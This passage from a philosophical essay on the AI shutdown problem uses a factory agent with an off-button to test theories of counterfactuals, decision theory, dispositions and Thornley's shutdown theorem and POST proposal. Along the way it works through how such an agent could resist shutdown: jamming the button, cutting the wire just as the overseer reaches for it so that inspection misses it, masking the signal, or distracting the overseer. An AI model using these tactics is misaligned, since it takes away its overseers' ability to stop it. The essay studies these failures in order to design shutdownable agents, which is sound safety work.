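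His example comes from equilibrium thermodynamics, which has no law of change over time for Maudlin's third step to use. A cylinder with a piston contains a gas whose pressure times volume, divided by absolute temperature, is constant. The cylinder breaks if any of these quantities reaches its limit. At present, the pressure and volume are at half their limits and the temperature is at a quarter of its limit. If we measure each quantity as a fraction of its limit, the constant is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1. Fletcher counts both of these counterfactuals as true:

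- *If the gas were twice as hot, the cylinder would not break.* The temperature would be 0.5, so pressure times volume would also be 0.5. Both could be about 0.71, which is below the limits.
- *If the gas were twice as hot and the piston were fixed, the cylinder would break.* The volume would stay at 0.5, so the pressure would have to reach 1.

Neither calculation needs a past or a miracle, but the first result is doubtful. At the higher temperature, the theory also allows a pressure of 0.5 and a volume of 1, which breaks the cylinder. This would happen if the piston moved freely against a constant outside pressure. Fletcher's ranking counts this case as less similar to the present one because the only relevant property is whether the cylinder breaks, and the present cylinder is unbroken. For a yes-or-no property like this, the ranking keeps the present answer whenever the theory allows it.

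An agent that used such a ranking could be complacent. Suppose its model leaves open whether an overseer whose button didn't work would smash the machine with a hammer. On any day when the machine is intact, the agent would conclude that the machine would have stayed intact even if the button had not worked. Fletcher accepts that the details of his rule may need revision, but he cares most about the general idea that the theory and the question together can determine which similarities count.

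We can apply Fletcher's method to the factory by treating the agent's equations as the theory. If the agent doesn't interfere with the button, the theory allows only two kinds of day, one where F, H, B and S are all 0 and one where they are all 1. The button is unpressed only in the first, so there are no alternatives to rank, and the lamp would have been dark if the button had not been pressed. The method rules out miracles by design, but it also prevents the agent from supposing that the lamp is lit and the button unpressed until the designer loosens the theory, as she had to do with List's rule.

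### What the agent holds fixed

These results suggest that whether a supposition needs a miracle depends on how much of the button press's causal history the model contains. We can test this by describing the same day in several ways. In each description, the lamp is lit, the overseer presses the button, and the agent supposes that she does not press it.

| The model contains | The agent holds fixed | What fails on the supposed day |
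|---|---|---|
| Button, stop and value | Nothing before the press | Nothing |
| Lamp, wish, button, stop and value | Nothing before the press | Nothing, but the lamp is dark |
| Lamp, wish, button, stop and value | The lit lamp | One of the equations from lamp to press |
| The same, with a telephone that might distract her | The lit lamp | Nothing, because the telephone rings |
| Every particle at every moment, with deterministic laws | The exact state at dawn | A law of physics |

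In the smallest model, the button is a background variable with a 0.2 chance of going down. The model allows both values, so the agent can suppose that the button stays up. Conditioning and intervening on the button give the same result, because the model contains no causes of the press whose probabilities conditioning could change.

The suggestion is therefore only partly right. Adding the lamp makes a conflict possible, but the agent can avoid it by letting the lamp be dark, and adding the telephone removes the conflict even if the lamp is lit. Something has to fail exactly when the model's equations and the facts the agent holds fixed together entail the press. Adding detail often leads to this because it gives the agent more facts to hold fixed. A conflict is unavoidable with deterministic physics and an exact past. The smallest model avoids one only because it has no dawn for the supposed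 day to match.

### What it costs to leave the causes out

Leaving the causes of the press out of the agent's model seems to hide the conflict, and it can make the agent worse at its job. Suppose that whenever the lamp lights, the fault does 4 units of damage before ten o'clock unless the agent slows the machine, which uses up 1 unit. An agent with the lamp in its model slows the machine only when the lamp is lit, and loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units a day on average. An agent without the lamp in its model must either slow the machine every morning, losing 1 unit a day, or never slow it, losing 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average. Its best policy is never to slow the machine, which still loses 0.6 units a day more than the first agent does.

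The designer could instead keep the lamp and the damage but leave out the link from the lamp to the overseer, and give the button an independent 0.2 probability of being pressed. The agent then slows the machine when it should, and can suppose that the button is unpressed while the lamp is lit without violating any equation. It plans for the same days as an agent using do(B=0) in the full model, but that agent deletes the link only for planning, whereas here the designer has deleted it in advance.

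Unlike planning under a supposition, this leaves the agent with the false belief that the lamp carries no information about whether the overseer will press the button. The agent would assign a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the lamp being lit and the button unpressed, which never happens when the agent leaves the button alone.

An agent that learns from experience would probably discover the link between the lamp and the press. If the two were independent, they would match on 68% of days (0.8² + 0.2²), so the chance of ten matching days in a row would be about 2%, and the chance of thirty would be about 1 in 100,000.

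Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about how much of the causal structure a capable agent must learn. The theorem uses shifts, which are interventions on the process that generates the agent's data, such as rewiring the lamp so that it lights every morning. It also uses regret, which is roughly how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If an agent's regret stays within a bound across a large enough set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in an industrial plant.

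*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that, to do well after a shift, an agent must know how its utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on through everything upstream. The theorem also implies that one could reconstruct this structure by asking the agent what it would do in different circumstances. So if a designer leaves an arrow out of her diagram, a capable agent may still have learned it.

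In the original factory, the lamp, the wish, the press and the stop all causally affect the day's value. An agent that could cope with rewired lamps and unfamiliar overseers would therefore have to learn the whole causal chain, so the small model could not be its only model. An agent that works in one unchanging factory might still manage without learning the whole chain.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion if the designer scores the agent as though it were never stopped. The overseer's wish to stop the agent and the button press then have no effect on its score, unless the overseer uses the hammer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to learn about them. The agent would still have to learn about the fault, because the damage affects its score.

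A capable agent could also predict with an accurate model and plan with a reduced one, much as Holtman's agent does. But if it has seen the lamp and uses that fact in planning, its accurate model entails a button press. It can then suppose that the button is not pressed only because its planning model omits a link that the agent knows exists.

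## Suppositions about the agent's own action

An agent's planning model usually also omits the link from the agent's own program to its action. In the factory model, J (1 if the agent jams the button) is a background variable with no equation. To calculate the value of 9 for jamming the button, the agent has to suppose that it jams the button, although it doesn't. Every planner does this, with or without an off-switch, because comparing two options requires supposing one that it won't take.

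The conflict between the past and the laws therefore returns. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world at dawn, which includes the agent's program, together entail that the agent leaves the button alone. A day on which it jams the button must therefore start from a different state or violate a law. As before, the agent can plan without settling the dispute between Lewis and Beebee about whether it could have done otherwise.

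### Why causal decision theory is exposed

Before it has decided, an agent can consider lawful days on which it jams the button and lawful days on which it doesn't, each with its own past. Evidential decision theory compares options this way, by conditioning on each, so it needs no miracle. The usual objection to it is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. An oracle has already predicted your choice, and she has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* calculates that, with an oracle who is right 99% of the time, the evidential value of taking the closed box alone is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. But the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

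Causal decision theory ranks options by what would happen if you took them. In the version that Gallow uses, the utility of an option x is the sum, over all outcomes o, of

Pr(if you chose x, o would result) × (the desirability of o)

In Newcomb's problem, your choice does not influence the prediction, so this theory holds the prediction fixed and recommends taking both boxes. But your choice does not influence the rest of the past or the laws of nature either, and under determinism it is impossible to hold all of that fixed while varying the choice.

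### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into bets. In Betting on the Past, as Kment presents it, you are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or not. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together entail that you do not raise it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Don't raise it | win $1 | lose $10 |

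In Lewis's worlds, yesterday would have been the same whatever the agent did today, so P would have had the same truth value. If p is her probability for P, raising her arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and not raising it is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. A causal decision theorist who uses Lewis's worlds therefore raises her arm, whatever p is. But P is true exactly when she does not raise it, so she is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she doesn't.

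A bet like this could lead an otherwise indifferent agent to jam its button. Let P be the claim that the dawn and the laws entail that the agent leaves the button alone. Suppose a stranger attaches the payoffs for raising to jamming, and the payoffs for not raising to leaving the button alone. If the agent plans for a day without a stop and holds P fixed, it values jamming at 9 + 11p − 1 = 11p + 8 and leaving the button alone at 10 + 11p − 10 = 11p. It therefore jams the button and gets 8, when it could have had 11.

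The stranger can settle the bet by watching the agent, so in effect he pays the agent 1 for leaving the button alone and charges it 1 for jamming. The agent would handle the offer correctly if he described it that way, but it goes wrong because its model treats P as a background variable. The designer could write P := 1 − J instead, but then her model would contain an equation in which today's action determines a fact about dawn.

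### Betting on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, Betting on the Laws, Alice is nearly certain of a deterministic law but concludes that she should deny it. In *Decision-making under determinism*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines her explaining the denial to a colleague. She would have to say that she believes the law, but that it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she would have said something false either way.

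Gallow gives a version with money. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that miracles never happen. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Suppose that you take *a* and get $10. In Lewis's worlds, taking *b* would have required a miracle, so you would have got $11. Suppose instead that you take *b* and get $1. Taking *a* would then have required a miracle, so you would have got nothing. In both cases *b* pays $1 more than *a*, so the theory recommends *b*, even though you know that *b* will pay $1 and *a* will pay $10.

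A similar problem arises if we keep the laws and change the past, as Dorr does. Gallow describes a second pair of bets with the same payoffs, on whether the universe began in a state *c*. You are certain that it did. If a different choice would have required a different beginning, the same calculation favours *b*.

| The bet is about whether | With Lewis's worlds | With Dorr's worlds |
|---|---|---|
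| yesterday and the actual laws entail what you do | chooses badly | chooses well |
| anything ever breaks a law | chooses badly | chooses well |
| the universe began in state *c* | chooses well | chooses badly |

James Joyce replies that if the past and the laws of nature settle what you do, you are not really choosing, so you should deliberate only on the assumption that they don't settle it. Kment answers with a bet on determinism. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who is nearly certain of determinism but ignores every deterministic possibility would bet against it to win $1. Joyce's reply is even harder to accept when the agent is a machine, since a program that compares two options and outputs the better one does so whether or not physics is deterministic.

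Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson suggest that you ignore any outcome that you are certain an option could produce only by breaking a law. This removes the $10 win for raising your arm and the $10 loss for not raising it, which gives the right answer in Betting on the Past. Kment shows that the rule fails when a coin toss is added. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Raising your arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and not raising it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each option can now win or lose without breaking a law, so the rule removes no outcomes, and raising your arm has the higher expected value (0.6p + 0.4 against 0.6p, where p is the probability of P). But P is false if you raise your arm and true if you don't, so raising it wins only with heads, 40% of the time, while not raising it wins with tails, 60% of the time.

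### Keeping both and giving up agglomeration

Gallow attributes these results to the counterfactuals and keeps causal decision theory. He applies the original argument to a choice between options. He finds it plausible that if you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same, and at least one actual truth would have been false. Under determinism, these three claims conflict with the closure premise. Denying the first leads to the bad bet on miracles, denying the second leads to the bad bet on the initial conditions, and denying the third would make all options equally good. Gallow therefore gives up closure, even in the restricted form Schwarz calls agglomeration, the principle that if two things would have been true, whatever they jointly entail would have been true too.

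On Gallow's account, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model makes it true once we set the antecedent variable. A model with a single equation is correct if it meets three conditions:

- its variables are distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values is possible;
- the equation still holds in all worlds not too different from ours when we vary the variables on its right-hand side;
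- none of those variables influences another.

The third condition seems to rule out a model that contains both your choice and a variable for miracles. In Lewis's worlds there is a miracle if you choose *b* and none if you choose *a*, so your choice appears to influence whether there is a miracle. Gallow replies that we should consider more than one world in which you choose *a*, since you could have chosen it in a slightly different way. These other worlds are not actual, so on Lewis's view each of them contains a miracle. Since some nearby worlds in which you choose *a* contain a miracle and the actual world does not, your choice does not determine whether there is one. The same reasoning applies to the initial conditions in Dorr's worlds. Because your choice influences neither miracles nor initial conditions, we hold both fixed when we vary it, and causal decision theory recommends *a*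 in both of Gallow's decisions.

He has an independent reason for considering several worlds. The Defenestration of Prague would not have happened without the birth of Jesus, because there would have been no Catholic Church and no religious dispute in Bohemia. But the birth did not determine the defenestration, since Jesus might never have become a religious leader if his childhood had been slightly different. If we looked only at the actual world when asking what the birth led to, we would have to say that every past event determines every later one.

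In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz replies that the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any other world is to it, so Gallow's closeness cannot measure similarity. He also asks about an act described so precisely that there are no relevantly different ways of doing it. This is a natural worry about software, whose options may be exact strings of digits. Gallow answers in the comments that something else in the world could still have been slightly different.

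Another of Schwarz's objections seems more damaging. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1, and let L be the claim that some law of this form holds without exception. Given the actual initial conditions, 1 leads to a history in which a certain catastrophe happened and you decline to bet that it didn't, while 0 leads to one in which it never happened and you take the bet. Because L doesn't specify the number, L and the initial conditions don't entail your choice, so Gallow's first condition allows all of these variables in one model. If we set your choice to "bet" and leave L and the initial conditions alone, the model implies that you win. The catastrophe would then never have happened if you had bet, which is the kind of control over the past that the account was meant to avoid.

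### Two good bets and their sum

Giving up agglomeration also causes trouble with combined bets. Schwarz imagines one deal that pays $1 if there is no miracle and loses $1 if there is, and another that pays $1 if the initial conditions are unchanged and loses $1 if they differ. On Gallow's account, the agent should accept each deal. But the account gives no recommendation about the two as a package, because no correct model contains the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together. Schwarz asks how an agent could be rationally required to accept each deal but not the package.

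Gallow accepts that it is unclear what to do with such bets, because it is unclear whether the combination is outside your control. Control does not obey agglomeration either, since two things can each be outside your control when their conjunction is not. Suppose you don't toss a coin. You cannot make it land heads or make it land tails, but you can make it false that it lands neither by tossing it. This observation doesn't help a planning agent, which has to assign some value to the combination.

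*Decision-making under determinism* considers a similar case. You have strong evidence for a deterministic law and for a claim about the early universe, which together entail that you will lower your arm. Lowering it signals that both are true, and raising it signals that at least one is false. You want your signal to be true. Every theory that evaluates options using possible worlds, including evidential decision theory, favours raising your arm, because in any possible world where you raise it, at least one of the two is false and your signal is true. This conflicts with the intuition that you should lower it, but that intuition is weaker here than in Ahmed's cases, since anyone who raises her arm is guaranteed to be right.

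Schwarz suggests that we might do without worlds here. In Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, a table lists states and options and assigns an outcome to each pair. One state can be "the law and the claim are both true", and the table can assign "signals falsely" to raising your arm in that state, even though nobody could raise an arm in it. But such outcomes are incomplete or inconsistent. If the law and the claim would both still be true and you would have raised your arm, the outcome is a contradiction, and it is unclear what value a contradiction has.

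The factory agent already plans with something like Savage's table. Its equations give a score of 9 for jamming the button, even on a day whose full description entails that the agent doesn't jam it. The agent needs only that score, so it never has to specify what else would be true that day if it jammed the button. This works as long as the score depends only on variables that the equations calculate, so it doesn't work for bets about the laws.

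### Assessing an option only where it is possible

Kment also uses possible worlds, but fewer of them. He starts from the principle that if you are certain of a fact, and certain that your decision does not affect it, you should remain certain of it when you suppose that you take an option. In Betting on the Past, you are certain that P is false if you raise your arm, and your decision does not affect this connection, so supposing that you raise your arm means supposing that you lose $1. Using Lewis's worlds gives the wrong answer because the connection fails in some of them.

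If the unaffected facts already determine that you will not take an option, there is no world where you take it and all those facts hold. Kment's solution is to define an option's utility as its expected value conditional on the option being compossible with the unaffected facts, meaning that they can all hold together. To evaluate jamming, the factory agent would consider only the possible states of the world at dawn from which the laws of nature allow it to jam the button. The rule gives the same results as evidential decision theory if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine its choice, and the same results as causal decision theory if it is certain that they don't. If the agent is uncertain, the results are a weighted average of the two.

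Kment accepts some surprising consequences. Suppose you must assert or deny a deterministic law, and there are three possibilities:

- with probability 0.6, the law is true and, with yesterday's state, entails that you deny it;
- with probability 0.1, the law is true and entails that you assert it;
- with probability 0.3, the law is false and chance leaves both options open.

The law is 70% likely to be true. But you could assert it only in the second and third cases, so under Kment's rule an assertion has a 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 chance of being true. You could deny it only in the first and third cases, so a denial has a 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 chance of being true. The rule therefore implies that you should deny the law, even though you think it is probably true.

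The rule also makes decisions depend on tiny differences in belief. In Newcomb's problem, with even odds that the million is in the box, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000 if you are certain that the unaffected facts make one choice 99.99% likely without settling it. If you are certain that they settle it, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. Kment finds this jump unsurprising because the probabilities conditional on each option's being possible jump at the same point. That is a fair explanation, but a designer would not want an agent's policy to depend on the difference between 0.9999 and 1, which no experiment could detect. If she tells the agent that its program and inputs fix what it does, Kment's rule makes it treat its own actions as evidence, and it risks choosing an action because it would indicate a good outcome rather than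 cause one.

### An agent that can read its own program

The conflict is sharper for an agent that can inspect its own program. If it could prove that the program returns J = 0 on today's inputs, then it would be a logical contradiction for the same program to return J = 1 on those inputs, and no miracle or different past could make that true. A different dawn might have contained a different program, but the agent is asking about the program it has. On Lewis's definition, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, so it would be true both that jamming the button would be worth 9 and that it would be worth a million.

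Soares and Fallenstein, who helped propose the five desiderata for shutdown, call reasoning from such antecedents counterpossible reasoning. Their *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) examines one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

The graphical approach adds a variable for the program's output and sets it by intervention, as in Pearl's method. Everything that depends on that output changes, including what an exact copy of the agent does in another factory. To draw the graph, the designer needs to know which other facts depend on the result of a computation, and there is no general method for working this out.

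An agent that uses proof search looks for proofs of statements such as "if the program returns J = 1, the day is worth at least 9" and takes the option with the best guarantee. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its antecedent is false. Suppose the agent found a proof that if it leaves the button alone, the day is worth 0. It would then jam the button, and that choice would make the antecedent false and the statement true, so the outcome could not refute the bad argument.

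One remedy is a rule that the agent must take any option it can prove it will not take. If its logic is sound, it can never find such a proof, so it cannot prove that any of its options is impossible. A designer might hesitate to include this rule when one of the options is jamming the button. In practice, an agent that must act before it could finish the proof cannot rule out either output, much like the factory agent at dawn. But this depends on a limit to its reasoning that a more capable agent might not have. Soares and Fallenstein's companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treats logical counterfactuals as an open problem and a promising direction for research.

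### What selects the reading?

Holguín and Teitel argue that the dispute between miracles and different pasts overlooks context. They support this with examples of suppositions under which neither the actual laws nor anything close to them would hold. One example concerns the physicist Hippolyte Fizeau, who measured the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel. Suppose he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel. Depending on the conversation, it can be equally natural to say that light would have been slightly faster than it is or that some other part of his apparatus would have been different.

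Decisions might pick out a standard reading of a counterfactual, since they exclude some readings. In Jackson's tenth-floor example, the remark that there would be a safety net if you jumped is true on a backtracking reading. But even if you would enjoy jumping into a net, "I should jump" seems to have no true reading when no net is there.

Suppositions about an agent's own action do not always hold the laws fixed or always hold the past fixed. Dorr's example of Frank, who cares above all that his favourite law is true, shows what goes wrong if a decision-maker always holds the past fixed. Holguín and Teitel give the opposite case. Lavinia believes that the actual history of the world is the best possible one, and she cares above all that it is the history that happened. If she always holds the laws fixed, then had she done anything other than what she actually does, every earlier moment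 would have been different. So if she expects to waste all her money on lottery tickets tomorrow, by this reasoning she should buy them, since otherwise history would probably have been worse. Holguín and Teitel conclude that people sometimes hold the past fixed when they decide and sometimes the laws, or else that ordinary counterfactuals are only a rough guide to rational choice.

Under either conclusion, English does not give a designer a reading to copy. Causal influence rules out the safety net, but it does not determine whether to hold the past or the laws fixed, because the agent influences neither. In some cases, what the agent's score depends on can determine this. Frank needs the laws held fixed, and Lavinia needs the past held fixed. The factory agent gets 10 and 9 on both readings unless someone offers it a bet on physics.

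The agent should not choose a reading by how good it makes the options look. Suppose its designers sometimes authorise it to jam the button for maintenance, and it earns 2 extra units on those days. The agent knows that it jams the button only with authorisation, and that nobody has authorised it today. It could reason that if it jammed the button, someone would have authorised it, so jamming would be worth 9 + 2 = 11 and leaving the button alone 10. This repeats the reasoning about the safety net, and an agent free to choose its own reading would have a motive to accept it.

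## Dispositions and conditional preferences instead of supposed worlds

Even when the lamp stays dark and nobody presses the button, the designer wants to say that the machine would stop if someone pressed it. For Lewis, this is true because of what happens in the closest worlds where someone presses the button. A simpler answer is that it is true because of the machine's current state, in which its wire is intact and its relay works. On this view, the machine has a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way to a stimulus. A thing can have a disposition even if the stimulus never comes, as a glass is fragile even while it sits in its box.

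*A powers theory of modality* (Jacobs, 2009) defends this answer for possibility in general. Jacobs thinks he could have been a truck driver because he has the right height, eyesight and strength, and because people like that can drive trucks as they are actually built. Other worlds seem irrelevant to him. If you heard that a book deep in the rain forest contained a story about your life as a truck driver, you would not think the story was why you could have been one. Learning that the story was an abstract object with no location would not make it more relevant. Jacobs admits that this is an appeal to intuition and refutes nobody, so he also offers a replacement for Lewis's truth conditions. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when the properties its antecedent picks out are a power whose every exercise would bring about the consequent.

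### Where the press comes from

In Jacobs's formal version, a chain is an endless sequence of stages. Each stage is a finite description of some properties and a power to bring about the next stage. To evaluate a counterfactual in a chain, we go to the first stage that settles whether the antecedent is true. If the antecedent is true there, the consequent must be true at the next stage. The counterfactual is true outright if it passes this test in every chain.

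For the shutdown button, one stage could be "button pressed, wire intact, power on" and the next "machine stopped". Since a stage is a finite description, it can leave out the lamp, the overseer and the morning's events. No law fails in such a chain, because everything in it does what it has the power to do.

The account therefore avoids a miracle by starting at the press. It doesn't explain how a press could have come about on a day when nothing was going to cause one, just as Maudlin's altered state came with no account of the morning before it. If we do want to include the morning, powers leave fewer options than Lewis's laws. Jacobs holds that a property which did not dispose particles to repel negatively charged ones would not be negative charge. If the powers in a nerve leave nothing to chance, then a nerve with the same properties in the same circumstances could not have fired differently.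 Lewis's small miracle would then be impossible, and only a different past could lead to the press.

Kodaj (2024) argues in *From Dispositions to Possible Worlds* that powers theorists cannot always stop at short chains. He counts it as true that if Nixon had pressed his button, energy would still have been conserved everywhere and at all times, because no one can violate the laws of physics. Lewis cannot be so confident, because his small miracle has to break some law. A chain that guarantees Kodaj's claim has to cover a whole alternative history, so it plays the same role as a possible world. This does not affect the designer's everyday claim about her wire. But whether a supposed day keeps both the past and the laws is a question about a whole history, and on that question powers theorists face the same choice as everyone else.

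The dispositional account also brings back similarity. As Kodaj points out, some chain contains a sorcerer who protects his favourite vase, so the vase survives being dropped. Likewise, in some chain the button is pressed but mice have gnawed through the wire. Jacobs excludes such cases with a rule he calls Normalcy, under which an antecedent describes a situation as close to the actual one as possible, first in its properties and then in what those properties can cause. If the lamp is actually lit, Normalcy would presumably keep it lit when the agent supposes the button unpressed, as Lewis's ranking does.

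### A wire that goes dead when someone needs it

Some philosophers hoped to define dispositions with simple conditionals, so that "fragile" would mean "would break if dropped". Kodaj reports that most now think the project failed. The best-known counterexample is C. B. Martin's electro-fink, a device that senses when a conductor touches a live wire and instantly cuts off the current. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

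A *fink* removes a disposition when the stimulus arrives. A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect, as packing material keeps a dropped glass from breaking. An agent could do either to its stop mechanism.

| What the agent does | Wire before the press | Wire during the press | Does the machine stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole | Whole | Yes |
| Cuts the wire when the overseer reaches out (fink) | Whole | Cut | No |
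| Drowns the signal in noise (mask) | Whole | Whole | No |

An agent with the original goal would prefer the fink. If cutting the wire uses up 1 unit, and the agent cuts it only when the overseer reaches for the button, the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Jamming the button at dawn is worth 9, and leaving it alone is worth 8. The fink is also harder to detect, since anyone who inspects the wire at dawn will see it is whole.

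In "Finkish Dispositions" (1997), Lewis tried to repair the conditional definition. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept that property for long enough, the property and the stimulus would together cause the response. The finked wire passes this test, since it would carry the signal if it stayed whole. So on Lewis's definition the wire is disposed to stop the machine, even when the machine will certainly not stop. The masked wire fails the test, because the machine keeps running even though the wire stays whole. That result seems wrong, since the wire works perfectly well.

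The distinction helps an engineer decide whether to repair the wire or restrain the agent. It is less useful to the overseer, who needs to know what will happen when she presses the button. The plain conditional is the right one for that purpose, whatever its faults as an account of what "disposed" means.

One could object that an agent wired into the machine is part of it, so the machine as a whole isn't disposed to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can fink its own dispositions. Randolph Clarke argues that it can, while others think that something that always prevents its own response lacks the disposition. A designer can avoid the dispute by making her claim about the machine with the agent included.

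### The press that tests the claim

She also has to specify the stimulus. Suppose the agent cuts the wire as soon as the overseer wants to stop it. Let W be 1 if the wire is whole, and let the equations be W := 1 − H and S := B × W. On a quiet day the designer checks her claim by setting the button:

- Under do(B=1), H stays 0, so W = 1 and S = 1. The machine stops.
- Under do(H=1), the overseer presses the button, but W = 0 and S = 0. The machine keeps running.

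On every day with a fault, the overseer already wants to stop the machine before she presses, so the second result is the one that matters. The first test passes a machine that she can never stop. Lewis's ranking has the same flaw, because it puts the miracle as late as possible, perhaps as a twitch in her finger, which gives the agent no warning.

This is a reason to specify how the stimulus is produced. "It would stop if the button went down" and "it would stop if the overseer saw a fault and pressed the button" describe different dispositions, and an agent that watches people can have the first without the second. An unannounced test press would have the same weakness as do(B=1), unless the tester first acted like an overseer whose machine was faulty.

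### Having an ability and using it

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara use dispositions to defend free will under determinism. Vihvelin takes abilities to be dispositions or bundles of them, and adapts Lewis's repaired definition. An overseer who pressed the button was able to hold back if, had she tried to and kept the relevant intrinsic properties, those properties and her trying would together have caused her to succeed. Fara holds that someone is able to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries. He uses masks to explain how she can keep an ability even when another person stands ready to prevent her from using it. On both accounts, people can have abilities that determinism ensures they never use, just as a glass is fragile even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that nobody will ever drop it.

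Clarke replies that such a capacity exists but leaves the main disputes about free will unresolved. An old objection to conditional accounts of ability suggests why. Suppose the overseer is so afraid of missing her production target that she cannot bring herself to try to press the button. She has the disposition, because she would succeed if she tried, but a designer would be wrong to rely on her.

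The dispositional accounts show that having an ability requires no miracle, because a person has the ability whether or not she uses it. But if she had used it, something would have had to cause her to try, and under determinism that still requires a different past or a broken law. Similarly, the claim that people *can* shut the agent down may be true in the sense that they are physically able to do it and the wiring works, even if the agent makes sure that they never try.

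### Thornley's theorem

A designer can also work on the agent's preferences directly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 about what these preferences must not be like, which Thorstad restates. In a *shutdown-influencing state*, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with some probability, or it can lower that probability or raise it. Thornley makes six assumptions:

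1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a prospect it likes better.
4. It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans backwards, by predicting what it would choose later.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

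Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers some prospect it expects without the press to some prospect it expects with it, and will reliably cause the press if its preference runs the other way. Suppose the agent in the factory loses nothing by jamming the button. It prefers a full day to a stopped one, and jamming raises the chance of a full day from 0.8 to 1, so by the third assumption it jams the button.

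Laws and possible worlds don't appear in the theorem, so replacing one account of counterfactuals with another will not avoid its conclusion. Thorstad questions whether real agents would satisfy the sixth assumption. Thornley himself proposes training agents that have no preference between being stopped early and being stopped late.

### Preferring to stop when asked

According to Thorstad, the theorem describes only an agent's unconditional preferences, which can differ from its conditional ones. When his dog picks something up on a walk, the dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but *given* that his owner has told him to drop it, he prefers to drop it, and he does. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step, at which a human may ask the agent to shut down.

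The shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now expect a better result from stopping. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will also distinguish between obeying the request and tampering with the button after it, even if everything later is the same, so it does not satisfy the sixth assumption. Thorstad concludes that the theorem shows shutdown to be difficult only for agents that are badly confused about human wishes or care little about them, and that a separate argument is needed to show that future agents will be like that.

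This seems a fair criticism of the theorem's use in arguments about catastrophe, but it is incomplete as a recipe for an agent, because a preference for stopping when asked doesn't include a preference for letting people ask. Suppose the factory agent gives disobeying a request a score below 0, so it always obeys. At dawn it can still distract the overseer for the day by giving up 1 unit. Leaving her alone is worth 8 and distracting her is worth 9, so it distracts her and never has to obey. Thorstad's own statement of the problem rules out preventing requests, so the agent would need a further preference that covers its choice at dawn.

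A conditional preference is itself a disposition, so it can be removed by a fink, which is something that removes a disposition when the disposition's trigger occurs. If reading the shutdown request made the agent stop caring about such requests, the agent would still pass every test of its preferences carried out before it read the request.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

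*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

There are two ways to lack a preference. If the agent is *indifferent*, any improvement to one side tips the balance. This is why scoring a stopped day at exactly 10 was so fragile. If it has a *preferential gap*, some improvements leave it as undecided as before, as when a slightly higher salary does not settle a choice between two very different careers. Thornley wants gaps between trajectories (courses of events up to shutdown) of different lengths. His argument runs as follows:

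1. Train the agent to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). It has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.
2. Extend this to lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The agent now has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.
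3. Assume that an agent will not pay to shift probability between things among which it has no preference. If an ice-cream seller spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't slip him a dollar to bias the wheel.
4. It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*. Stated exactly, if two lotteries cover the same lengths, and the first is at least as good given each length and better given some length, the agent reliably chooses the first.
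5. Assume finally that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one. Then it never resists shutdown as long as resisting has a cost of the kind described in step 4.

The original factory example needs a small change before this applies. A jammed button is impossible to press there, so jamming allows only a full day, while leaving the button alone allows a full day or a stopped one. Because the two options don't allow the same lengths, by step 2 the agent would choose between them at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero. If it did, and it updated its beliefs by conditioning, no evidence could change its mind. We therefore assume that the jam fails one time in a hundred.

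| Option | Given a stop | Given no stop | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Jam it | −1 | 9 | 8.98 |

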